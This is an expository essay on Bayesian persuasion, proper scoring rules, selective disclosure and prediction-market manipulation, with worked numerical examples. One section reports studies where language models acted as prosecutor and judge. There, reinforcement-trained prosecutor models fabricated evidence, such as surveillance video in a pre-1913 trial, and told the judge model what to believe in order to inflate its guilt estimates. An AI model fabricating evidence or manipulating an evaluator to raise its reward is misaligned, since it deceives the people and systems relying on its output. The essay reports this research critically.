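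Real forecasters don't quite follow this rule. Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Movement in prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. The forecasters' excess movement doesn't show that anyone was manipulating them, since overreacting to ordinary news also produces it. But a persuader with many messages can exploit a judge who overreacts.

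### How far a limited amount of information can move a report

A persuader may have little information to give. The information conveyed, I, is the judge's average gain in log score from listening, which equals the average drop in the judge's uncertainty. In the trial, that uncertainty falls from 0.611 nats to 0.416, so I is 0.195 nats.

The log-score penalty for a misreport is always at least twice the squared distance between belief and report. I is therefore at least twice the average squared shift, which in turn is at least twice the square of the average shift. Rearranging gives

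average shift ≤ √(I/2).

For the trial, this bound is about 0.31, and the actual average shift is 0.24. The formula is the bribe bound, √(2B/(λβ)), with λ = 4 and information in place of B/β, the money per unit of stakes. Because of the square root, cutting the information to a quarter only halves the bound. The bound is most useful when information is scarce. At 0.01 nats it limits the average shift to 0.07, but for a prosecutor who reveals the truth it is 0.55, well above the real maximum of 0.42.

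A limit on how much information the prosecutor can convey also limits how often the judge's belief can reach a threshold t above the prior p. The probability is at most I/D(t, p), where I is the information conveyed and D is the divergence for the log score. Moving a belief from 0.3 to 0.5 takes about 0.087 nats, so a prosecutor who can convey only 0.02 nats can get convictions in at most 23% of cases.

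### Why the judge's expected score cannot fall

An aware judge can always ignore the persuader and report the prior, so making the best use of a message can't lower the judge's expected score (this also follows from the convexity of G). Under the Brier score, the expected gain equals the average squared shift, so any shift a persuader gets from an aware judge comes with a matching improvement in expected accuracy.

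The guarantee holds only on average. When an innocent defendant tests positive, the judge's Brier loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The guarantee also depends on the judge knowing the disclosure rule. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that a forecaster who updates on the wrong disclosure rule has a lower expected score than one who knows the right rule. The score can even be worse than with no message. If the prosecutor secretly swapped the test for one that comes up positive for everybody, a judge who still believed in the old test would report 0.5 every time. The expected loss would be 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a judge who had heard nothing.

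### Who gains from choosing the evidence

Since the average report is fixed, a persuader gains only if the payoff from some reports is more than proportional to their distance from the prior. The prosecutor's payoff is zero for any report below 0.5 and jumps to one at 0.5. Lowering a report from 0.3 to 0 doesn't reduce the prosecutor's payoff, because the court would acquit either way, and it allows other reports to rise to 0.5.

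The persuader's gain can be read from a graph of their payoff against the judge's belief. If a rule leaves the judge with one of two beliefs, the persuader's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. In the trial, the best line runs from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the curve of the highest payoffs reachable this way the *concave closure*, and the persuader benefits exactly when it lies above the original graph at the prior.

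The method also explains two features of the prosecutor's test. Every guilty defendant tests positive, because one who tested negative would be acquitted and would not raise the judge's belief about those who test positive. A positive result brings that belief to exactly 0.5, because if it were higher, the prosecutor could win more convictions by letting more innocent defendants test positive. If the prior were already 0.6, the prosecutor would do best to order no tests.

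A persuader who earns a fixed amount for each point of the report gains nothing from choosing what evidence to show an aware judge. Every rule for choosing evidence yields the same average report, and because the persuader's pay rises in a straight line with the report, average pay is the same too. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general model includes a case that is, in effect, a Brier judge facing this persuader. Bribing the judge by the point, by contrast, shifts the report however small the payment is.

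Other payoffs favour revealing everything or revealing nothing. A persuader who earns the square of the report should reveal everything, which brings 0.30 on average, compared with 0.09 for silence. If the payoff is the square root of the report, the persuader should stay silent, because silence earns about 0.55 and full disclosure still averages 0.30. In the trial, the court sets the threshold, not the scoring rule. A payer who wants to know how much influence a persuader might seek should look at how people will use the report.

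### What the persuader can find out

The prosecutor in the example could order a test of any quality, up to one that reveals the truth, but most persuaders can't learn that much. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by treating the most informative result the persuader could obtain as if it were the truth. The persuader then decides only how much to blur that result, and blurring can't spread the judge's beliefs wider than the original result would.

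Suppose the best available evidence is a witness who is right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The probability of guilt is 0.63 if the witness accuses the defendant and 0.10 otherwise. No way of reporting the testimony can move the judge's belief outside that range, so a court that required a probability of 0.7 would never convict. If the threshold is 0.5, reporting the testimony faithfully leads to conviction 38% of the time. The prosecutor can do better by passing on every accusation and reporting each clearance as an accusation with probability 1/5. The judge, who knows the procedure, then assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 after a reported accusation, which is just enough to convict. The conviction rate rises to 50.4%, the highest possible with this witness, compared with 60% if the prosecutor could uncover the truth.

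Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the model to cases where information has a cost proportional to the expected fall in the judge's uncertainty, and show that the method of drawing lines still works. If one nat costs as much as a conviction is worth, the prosecutor's best test leaves the judge with a belief of about 0.035 after a negative result instead of zero. Proving innocence beyond doubt would take more information and raise the conviction rate only from 57% to 60%. Once a nat costs more than about 11.5 convictions are worth, the prosecutor runs no test at all, because each conviction requires moving the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, which takes at least 0.087 nats.

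### What happens without commitment

This depends on the prosecutor reporting the result truthfully. If nothing enforced that, the prosecutor would claim a positive result every time. The judge would expect this, so the claim would have a likelihood ratio of one and the judge's report would stay at 0.3. The prosecutor would get no convictions, rather than convictions in 60% of cases, and the judge's expected Brier loss would rise from 0.15 back to 0.21. Both would be better off if the prosecutor could commit to reporting truthfully.

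Economists call messages that anyone can send freely and that prove nothing *cheap talk*. Such messages can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly agree, or when the judge thinks the speaker may be honest, but this prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating benefits a persuader more than committing to the best rule. The 60% is therefore a ceiling for any prosecutor the judge understands, including one who can lie or withhold evidence.

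Several institutions nearly provide commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Major medical journals accept clinical trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling anyone. A school that adopts a coarse grading policy commits itself to hiding the finer differences between its students. Giving the prosecutor some freedom to conceal results makes no difference if the judge knows which test the prosecutor ordered and can verify whatever the prosecutor does say.

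Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the *Brady* rule makes another of their assumptions more important, namely that the prosecutor controls all the evidence. If an unexpected witness turns up, the prosecutor has to disclose that too. The optimal test leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5, so even weak evidence of innocence is enough to prevent a conviction. For example, a new fact that is 0.9 times as likely to appear for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one lowers the belief to 0.47.

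### Language models as prosecutor and judge

Two recent studies used language models in courtroom settings. One recorded the judge's probabilities, which moved much further than an aware judge's would, though neither study was designed to test whether the judge's average report stays the same.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, play both the prosecutor and the judge in the original trial. A model invented each case, with one decisive piece of evidence and two ambiguous ones, and the prosecutor chose how to present them. In theory, the prosecutor does best by describing an innocent defendant as guilty 3/7 of the time. The researchers used a search algorithm, rather than retraining the model, to repeatedly look for better style instructions for each side, such as the tone of the argument, given what the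 other side was doing. To imitate commitment, they wrote the prosecutor's instructions and the probability of each one into the judge's prompt.

After ten rounds of search, the amount the two sides could still gain by changing strategy had fallen to about 0.1, on a scale where a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor. Li and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the theoretical solution. This is evidence that a search can bring two models close to the predicted behaviour when it improves both the prosecutor's and the judge's instructions. It is weak evidence about model judges that haven't been tuned for the game. The judge also gave verdicts instead of probabilities, so nobody can check its average report.

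One of their results fits the theory poorly. When they removed the prosecutor's rule from the judge's prompt, the rate of lying hardly changed, although persuasion should have collapsed in a single round of cheap talk. They suggest that repeated play gave the prosecutor a reputation to protect, which can replace commitment. The judge may also have made little use of the rule even when it was in the prompt.

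*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* takes another approach to the same problem.

In this 2025 paper, the persuader explains its disclosure rule during the conversation. But unless something holds the persuader to that rule, the judge has to assess the explanation like any other claim.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors using records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. They used 1,121 cases for training and another 100 for testing. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as judge and estimated the probability of guilt after each turn. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

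This prosecutor is rewarded in proportion to how far it raises the judge's probability, so it would gain nothing on average from an aware judge. Yet with a judge told to start from a probability of 0.1 and to update reluctantly, untrained prosecutors already raised the probability by an average of 0.49 (Qwen3-4B) and 0.37 (Qwen3-8B). After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 0.86, to about 0.96. An aware judge with a prior of 0.1 would expect to reach 0.5 in at most one case in five, whereas an average of 0.96 means this judge reached 0.5 in at least 92% of cases. The average squared shift was at least 0.74, about eight times the limit of 0.09 for an aware judge.

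The comparison needs care because the prior of 0.1 was an instruction to the judge, not the actual rate of guilt in the 100 cases. If most defendants were guilty, good evidence should have raised the average report, and a prosecutor that learned to reveal more of the real evidence could have raised it further.

But training also led the prosecutors to invent more claims, from about one per case to more than six against this judge. One trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, though the trial took place no later than 1913. The judge had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was *always true*. Because of this false assurance, the judge didn't meet the conditions under which the limits hold, and some of the excess is due to it.

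The instruction can't fully explain the judge's apparent credulity. Telling the judge what to believe, for instance that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%, was among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts. Such a statement adds no evidence, so an aware judge would give it a likelihood ratio close to one. Wei and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the prosecutor's prompt, but this is still a correlation. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts.

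They then trained prosecutors with a penalty for each forbidden tactic, including fabrication and telling the judge what to believe. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used less than half as many of these tactics, and the judge's average shift had grown by only about a quarter from its starting value. Teaching the prosecutors to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at detecting them but barely reduced their use of forbidden tactics. The judge earned no score for accuracy in any of these experiments, so they can't show whether training it under a proper scoring rule would have made it harder to fool.

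## An adviser who shows only favourable evidence

The prosecutor had to choose a test before knowing its result, but most advisers see their results first and then decide which ones to mention. Suppose a company sells a treatment that succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is poor. A judge whose prior is 0.5 has to state the probability that the treatment is good. The company has run 20 trials, but it shows the judge only five genuine successes and withholds the other 15 results.

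A success is 1.5 times as likely with a good treatment as with a poor one. A naive judge treats the five successes as if they were the only trials and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one. The odds become about 7.6 to 1, or a belief of 0.88.

An aware judge knows that the company ran 20 trials and would show five successes whenever it had them. A good treatment produces at least five successes 99.97% of the time. A poor one does so 94.9% of the time, since even a poor treatment succeeds in eight of 20 trials on average. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.05, and the judge's belief rises only to 0.51.

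The naive judge's expected Brier loss is about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the company. But after seeing the five successes, this judge expects a loss of only 0.10, so higher stakes wouldn't help.

### Trials run and results shown

The company is limited in both the number of trials it can run and the number of results it can show. The shift in a naive judge's belief depends on how many successes the company shows. Five successes raise the judge's belief that the treatment is good to 0.88, and ten raise it to 0.98. Running more trials makes the company more likely to have enough successes to show. A poor treatment has only a 1% chance of succeeding in five trials out of five, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least five times in 20 trials. Each success takes 2.5 trials on average, so about 30 trials are enough to make a naive judge 99% sure that a poor treatment is good.

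For an aware judge, the same five successes are weaker evidence as the number of trials grows. The table assumes that the company shows as many successes as it can, up to five, and that the judge knows this.

| Trials run | Belief after five successes | Belief after only four | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.189 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.223 |
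| 20 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.244 |

In every row, a naive judge would report 0.88 after five successes and 0.84 after four. An aware judge who sees only four successes from 20 trials concludes that the other 16 failed.

More trials don't always hurt the aware judge, whose expected loss is lower with ten trials than with five. A poor treatment often yields fewer than five successes in ten trials, and the judge learns from the shortfall. With 20 trials there is almost never a shortfall. Letting the company show more results also helps the judge. Ten successes from 20 trials would justify a belief of 0.78, and twelve would justify 0.91.

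All these figures assume the judge knows how many trials there were. Suppose the judge thinks the company ran either five or 20, and gives 20 a probability of 10%. The judge's belief after seeing five successes is then 0.62 rather than 0.88. Seeing the successes also raises the probability of 20 trials from 10% to 71%, because five successes are rare in five trials but at least five are nearly certain in 20.

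A little doubt about the number of trials therefore protects the judge well, but it also penalizes an honest company that ran only five. That company would gain from registering its trials in advance, which would prove the number. A judge who never considers that some trials may be hidden gets no protection.

### Why silence is bad news

Now suppose the judge can read all 20 results and knows that the company has them. If the judge's belief stayed at 0.5 when a company published nothing, any company with 11 or more successes would publish its full record to raise it. Only companies with ten or fewer successes would stay silent, so the judge's belief after silence should be 0.22. But companies with nine or ten successes would then publish, since their records would raise the belief to 0.31 and 0.50. That would leave only companies with eight or fewer successes silent, and the belief after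 silence should fall to 0.09. A company with eight successes would publish too, and so on until only a company with no successes had nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this *unravelling*, and it also applies to partial records. If the company could have shown all 20 results but shows only five successes, the judge assumes that the other 15 trials failed and reports 0.02. The same five genuine successes can justify a report of 0.88, 0.51 or 0.02, depending on what else the company could have shown.

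Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved the general result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds facts only if the buyer's estimate of quality will be at least as high as under full disclosure. But an aware buyer's estimates have the same average under any disclosure strategy, for the same reason that the prosecutor couldn't change the judge's average report. Since the estimates are never lower than under full disclosure and have the same average, they can't be higher either. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

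The proof assumes that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested that a salesman could conceal information if the number of facts he held were random and impossible to verify, but left that case open. In the treatment example, suppose the company is equally likely to have run its 20 trials or none, and a company without results can't prove that it has none. A judge who hears nothing then settles on a belief of 0.39. Companies with nine or fewer successes stay silent, and the judge can't distinguish them from companies with no data, although their records would have justified a belief of 0.31 at most. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) traces models of this kind to a 1985 paper by Dye.

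Unravelling is also incomplete when the judge can't take in all the evidence. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only some of the results, the salesman can do no better than to show the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one shown. The aware judge who sees five results out of 20 is in the same position as this buyer.

Courts face the same problem with documents and other hard evidence. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) look for conditions under which such evidence is valuable across a range of assumptions about how the people involved reason and behave. These conditions fail when the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value, as with the company with 15 hidden results.

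### What judges do when they know the budget

Farina and colleagues tested selective disclosure on 414 students. An urn was red or yellow with equal chance, and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The adviser knew the colour, drew a number of balls and could show the judge one of them, or three in other sessions. The judge knew how many balls the adviser had drawn. The adviser earned more when the judge gave red a higher probability. The judge's score came from a quadratic rule, which is proper, and set the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion.

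When the adviser had drawn only one ball and showed an A, judges reported 0.82 on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for an A drawn at random. When the adviser had 50 balls to choose from, the average report after an A fell to 0.64. The judges clearly understood that the adviser was selecting, but they did not lower their reports enough. Among 50 balls there is almost always an A, whatever the colour of the urn, so an A from an adviser who always shows the best ball justifies a report of only 0.50.

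Part of the difference is reasonable, because some advisers didn't always show the best ball. A minority avoided showing high letters when the urn was yellow, even though this cost them money. Farina and colleagues therefore also compared the judges' reports with the best response to what the advisers actually did. By that standard, reports in the sessions with 50 balls were still 10 to 12 percentage points too high on average.

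In sessions where advisers could show every ball, judges were also too generous to those who showed none, giving reports 10 to 15 points higher than the evidence justified. Advisers in those sessions held back about a third of their balls. Advisers with 10 or 50 balls to choose from nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed, so requiring them to show the maximum would have changed little.

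These results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, after the judges had repeatedly seen which balls each adviser had been holding. The judges still made the error even though they were paid for accuracy, had practised and knew the number of draws. Farina and colleagues say that a mixture of aware and naive judges would produce the same pattern. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, increased the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected judges to be suspicious of omissions, but the judges became no more suspicious.

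### When good selections are hard to find

Choosing what to show is easy in the treatment example because every success helps. It is harder when the meaning of one fact depends on the others. For example, a suspect's debts may mean little until the judge also hears about an insurance policy. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proves that deciding whether any selection of facts can raise a belief above a given level is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

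The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz acknowledges that cherry-picking is often easy. The judge in his model is also naive and updates on the facts without considering that somebody chose them. Still, the result suggests that a persuader is also limited by the effort or computing power they can spend on the search. He gives a matching result for explanations of facts that are already public. A judge may be able to easily check an explanation they could not have thought of, so a persuader with no private evidence may still be able to influence them.

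### Supplying the explanation instead of the facts

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who do not change the data but offer an explanation of them. An explanation gives the probability of the data if the event is true and if it is false. The judge already has one explanation and switches to the persuader's only if it makes the observed data at least as probable as the original does. The judge's prior does not change.

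Let p be the prior. Under the persuader's explanation, let a be the probability of the data if the event is true and b the probability if it is false. The overall probability of the data, or the *fit*, is

fit = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior as p × a / fit. Since a is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the posterior is at most p/fit. The judge also requires the fit to be at least F, the probability of the data under the judge's own explanation. Therefore

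posterior ≤ p/F.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a fund is good, and the fund had high returns last year. If the investor's own explanation gave high returns a probability of 0.25, a broker can raise the investor's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The broker can do this by claiming that all good funds have high returns and that one bad fund in 16 does too. Claiming instead that no bad funds have high returns would make the investor certain, if they believed it. But they would reject that claim because it gives high returns a probability of just 0.2, so it fits worse than their own explanation.

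The broker can shift the investor's belief further when the data are surprising, because the investor's own explanation then sets a lower standard for the broker's to meet. In the original example, the investor expects high returns from 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones, so F is 0.35. The investor's own explanation gives a belief of 0.43 that the fund is good, and the broker can raise it to 0.57 at most. If returns are so high that the investor had given them a probability of only 0.07, the claim that only good funds do so well fits better than the investor's own explanation, and the broker can make the investor certain that the fund is good.

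The bound restricts how far a persuader can raise belief in something the judge thinks unlikely, but it restricts lowering that belief much less. When the broker pushes the investor's belief down, 1 − posterior can be at most (1 − p)/F. With p = 0.2 and F = 0.25, this maximum is 3.2, which has no effect because 1 − posterior can never exceed 1.

### Choosing the explanation after seeing the data

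A persuader who supplies explanations after the fact can move even the judge's average report. If the fund has low returns, which the investor gives a probability of 0.65, the broker can say that good funds always start with a weak year. The ceiling is then 0.2/0.65, about 0.31, compared with 0.08 on the investor's own reading. The investor's average report becomes

0.35 × 0.57 + 0.65 × 0.31 = 0.40,

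twice the prior, assuming that the investor's own explanation was right. The expected Brier loss rises from 0.13 to 0.17. An investor who had ignored the returns altogether would have lost 0.16.

A public record of all 20 trials wouldn't protect the judge from this kind of persuasion. Suppose the treatment succeeded in two of the first ten trials and six of the last ten. Eight successes in 20 justify a belief of only 0.16. The company then explains that it changed its procedure halfway through, so the first ten trials aren't evidence about the treatment it now sells. If so, the last ten trials justify a belief of 0.69. The judge adopts this explanation, even if the improvement was pure luck, because it accounts for the improvement and so makes the record about 1.5 times as probable as the judge's own explanation does.

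Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a similar example about an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who considers all five puts the next company's chance of success at 57%. The claim that only the last three matter raises that estimate to 80% and fits the record almost five times as well.

The formula sets no ceiling in the treatment example. Under the judge's own explanation, this exact sequence of 20 results had a probability below one in a million, so p/F is far above 1. The judge is protected only by refusing to consider certain explanations. The formula generally sets no ceiling for long records either, because any particular long sequence is improbable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can produce any belief that the unambiguous data haven't ruled out. More unambiguous data narrow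 the range of beliefs the persuader can produce.

The judge's test resembles a scoring rule. The logarithm of an explanation's fit is the total log score a forecaster would have received by using that explanation to predict the results one at a time. A judge who adopts the best-fitting explanation is therefore choosing the forecaster with the highest score, but the company wrote its explanation after seeing the results. A fairer test would score both explanations on the next ten trials.

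Three assumptions make this judge easy to persuade: the judge adopts one explanation outright, ignores the persuader's motives and never invents a new explanation. A judge who began with equal weight on the company's explanation and their own, then averaged the two according to how well each fit the record, would report 0.48 instead of 0.69. The report would be lower still if the judge allowed for all the other places where the company could have divided the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results hold in weaker form when judges average explanations or demand a better fit from biased persuaders.

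Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily help either. A rival of the broker could say that high returns were inevitable for good and bad funds alike. Under that explanation the data had a probability of 1, so no other explanation can fit better. The investor's belief then goes back to 0.2, even though the high returns justified 0.43.

It is less clear how often people choose explanations by fit. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which some people did so, while others who couldn't identify the right explanation reasoned from the worst case. The paper's model is stricter and requires an explanation to agree with the whole distribution of the data, which rules out stories that fit only the quirks of a small sample. A judge with only 20 results can't apply that test to the company's story about its changed procedure.

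## A manipulator in a prediction market

An adviser risks nothing by showing a judge only the best results, but a persuader in a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen, has to put money behind the claim. The market price is a public estimate of the event's probability, so anyone who cares about that estimate may want to trade just to move it. A persuader who does this is a *manipulator*. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, reports that before the 1999 Berlin state elections, one party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts, which temporarily affected the price.

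### How traders share a scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson turned proper scoring rules into a market. The operator posts a starting probability, and traders arrive one at a time. Each may replace the current probability p with a new one, q. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of q minus the score of p, or pays the difference if it is negative. Under the log score, the payment is

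b ln(q/p) if the event happens,
b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

The multiplier b, called the *liquidity*, plays the same role as the stakes β for a single judge. Traders can't change the score of the price they found, so those who trade only once do best by moving the price to their own belief. Those who can trade again may profit by misleading others first and correcting the price later. Every trader is a scored judge whose trade is also evidence for the next judge.

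The total the operator pays depends only on the first and last prices. If one trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 and another moves it to 0.8, the score for 0.6 cancels out. A log-rule market that opens at 0.5 can cost the operator at most b ln 2, or $69 at b = $100. In practice, traders usually buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens, and the share price is the probability.

### How far a money budget reaches

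A manipulator who raises the price loses money only if the event fails to happen, and the loss is then b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If the manipulator can afford to lose at most B, the highest price within reach is

q = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−B/b).

At p = 0.5, b = $100 and B = $50, a manipulator can raise the price to about 0.70. Each further $69 of possible loss halves the remaining distance to 1, so no finite budget can raise the price to 1. By the same reasoning, a manipulator who wants a low price can push it down to pe^(−B/b).

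The manipulator's expected loss is usually much less than B. In the example, the trade earns $33 if the event happens and loses $50 if it doesn't, so a manipulator who thinks the chances are even expects to lose only about $8. A single expert with the same belief and stakes would need a bribe of at least that much to make the same misreport. The table shows what a $50 budget can do from other starting prices.

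| Starting price | Highest price within reach | Gain if the event happens | Expected loss if the starting price was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | $151 | $30 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | $33 | $8 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | $4 | $1 |

A manipulator needs little cash to make an unlikely event look likely, but has a high expected loss. A manipulator who disagrees with the current price expects to lose less. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 and pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.7 expects to lose about 10 cents, because the expected profit from moving the price to 0.6 almost covers the expected loss from moving it from there to 0.7.

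The operator can make the market harder to move by raising b. At b = $1,000, the same $50 moves the price only from 0.5 to 0.52, but the operator could lose up to $693.

### When small budgets add up

The Berlin party asked many members to buy a little each. In a log-rule market on a single event, this works as well as one large purchase. A first buyer with $25 to lose moves the price from 0.5 to 0.61, and a second with $25 moves it to 0.70, the same price one buyer with $50 would have reached. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) calls this *budget additivity*, meaning that traders with the same belief have the same combined effect as one trader with all their money.

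Under the Brier score, a trader who can lose B can raise the price from p to √(p² + B/b), or to 1 if that is lower, and budgets again add up. Devanur and colleagues prove that budgets add up in every market on a single yes-or-no question, whichever proper rule sets its prices, and in any collection of independent yes-or-no questions.

The rules differ when several securities depend on the same outcomes. Devanur and colleagues give an example with two securities, three possible outcomes and a quadratic rule. One trader with a budget of 1.215 can move both prices all the way to their belief. Three traders with the same belief and the same total budget, split into 0.09, 0.56 and 0.565, stop slightly short. The first stage of the move makes money in one of the outcomes where the later stages lose money, and only a single trader can set that gain against the losses. A generalized log rule would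 be additive in this example.

Most deployed markets of this type use the log rule to price each of a set of independent questions, and these markets are also additive. A limit on how much each account can lose therefore won't stop a manipulator who has many accounts or supporters.

### How the next trader should read the price

Suppose a market asks whether a scientific paper will get more than 100 citations in two years, and the price starts at 0.5. The first trader normally has evidence that justifies a price of 0.9 in 5% of cases, 0.7 in 25% and 0.4 in 70%. But this trader may instead be the paper's author, who has no evidence and wants the final price to be as high as possible, regardless of trading losses. The next trader has no evidence either and must decide how much of the price change to believe.

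*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) analyses this kind of market, including cases where the next trader also has evidence. The result depends on what the next trader suspects.

If the next trader *knows* the first is a manipulator, they assign the first trade a likelihood ratio of one and move the price back to 0.5. They expect to gain what the manipulator expected to lose, which is $51 if the manipulator had moved the price to 0.9 with b = $100. A known manipulator therefore affects the final price only if nobody trades afterwards.

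If the next trader suspects nothing, the manipulator imitates a trader with the strongest evidence and moves the price to 0.9, where it stays. Moving it higher, say to 0.95, would be a mistake because no honest trader would have evidence for that price.

When the next trader only suspects manipulation, always claiming the strongest evidence may not work. Suppose the next trader thinks there is a 20% chance that the first is a manipulator. If manipulators always moved the price to 0.9, most moves to 0.9 would come from them, since honest traders rarely have such strong evidence, and the next trader's belief would be only 0.57. A manipulator could then do better by choosing 0.7, which the next trader would fully accept. But if manipulators always chose 0.7, the next trader would fully accept a move to 0.9. Huang and Shoham prove that the manipulator has to randomize among the strongest signals.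 In this example, the manipulator chooses 0.9 with probability 3/7 and 0.7 otherwise, and the next trader settles on 0.63 after either move.

A 20% suspicion therefore reduces the manipulator's shift from 0.40 to 0.13. It also reduces the influence of honest traders, since one with real evidence for 0.9 moves the final price only to 0.63. The average final price across honest traders and manipulators is still 0.5, as it was for the judge who understood the prosecutor. To make this correction, the next trader must know how common manipulators are and how often honest traders have strong evidence.

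### Slowing the market down

Huang and Shoham also propose a remedy for the worst case, in which nobody suspects the manipulator. The operator limits how far a trader can move the price in one turn and lets everyone take repeated turns. Traders who move the price by less than the limit have shown all their evidence. A manipulator imitating very strong evidence will usually keep moving the price longer than the honest traders do. The operator therefore stops the market when only one trader has evidence left to show, and uses the price at that point.

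The simulated markets had two to four traders, each with 100 possible signals, and limits from 0.01 to 0.50 per turn. With small limits, the error in the early-stopping price could be as little as a tenth of the error in the price the market would eventually have reached. In the two-trader markets, when limits were small enough, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time in most settings, compared with 50% without limits. With the best limit, trading often finished in fewer than ten rounds. Very small limits sometimes reduced accuracy, because an honest trader could use up a whole turn without revealing anything.

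The method helped least when honest traders usually had strong favourable evidence too, because the manipulator then looked much like them. It also assumes the manipulator doesn't adapt. A manipulator who knew the stopping rule could imitate somewhat weaker evidence and finish early, so that the false signal was already in the price when the operator stopped the market. The honest traders in the simulations considered only the profit from their current turn.

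### When a loss makes a claim credible

The manipulator in Huang and Shoham's model has no useful evidence, so an aware trader has no reason to change their forecast in response to its trades. Chen and colleagues study a trader who has both useful evidence and an outside interest, and who cares about trading losses. Their example is a vaccine maker in a market on whether flu will be widespread. The government will buy more vaccine if the final price is high, and everybody knows the maker would profit.

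In one of their numerical cases, the maker's evidence justifies a price of either 0.64 or 0.54. Another trader with separate evidence then trades. We can scale the case so that b = $100 and the maker earns $1 outside the market for each percentage point on the final price. If the second trader assumed that every move honestly reflected the maker's evidence, a maker with the weaker evidence would pretend to have the stronger. Moving the price to 0.64 instead of 0.54 would cost the maker $2.10 in expected score but raise the final price by ten points on average, which is worth $10.

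A maker with the stronger evidence believes 0.64 and can prove it by overshooting to about 0.75. This move costs that maker only $2.80, but it would cost a maker with the weaker evidence the full $10, so copying it isn't worthwhile. The costs differ because the scoring rule penalizes an exaggeration more when the evidence is weaker. The second trader can therefore infer the maker's evidence exactly and combine it with their own, and the final price is as accurate as if nobody had an outside interest.

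Chen and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists under the log rule only if the maker is willing to push the price at least as far with strong evidence as with weak evidence. The condition holds here, since the limits are about 0.83 with strong evidence and 0.75 with weak. It always holds when the two traders' signals are statistically independent.

Even then, other equilibria may exist. In the same example, the maker could move the price to 0.64 whatever the evidence, and the second trader could treat any other move as a sign of weak evidence. Neither would gain by changing their behaviour, and the final price would never reflect the maker's evidence. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the informative outcome, such as its higher total payoff in some cases, but they don't claim that traders will always reach it.

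Full disclosure can become impossible if the second trader isn't sure that the maker has an outside interest. A trader with strong evidence and no outside interest would move the price to 0.64. A maker with weak evidence and a large enough hidden interest would then copy that move, even if hidden interests are rare. Publishing traders' outside interests therefore helps the next trader interpret their moves, even if it doesn't remove the temptation to mislead.

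### Why a manipulator might improve accuracy

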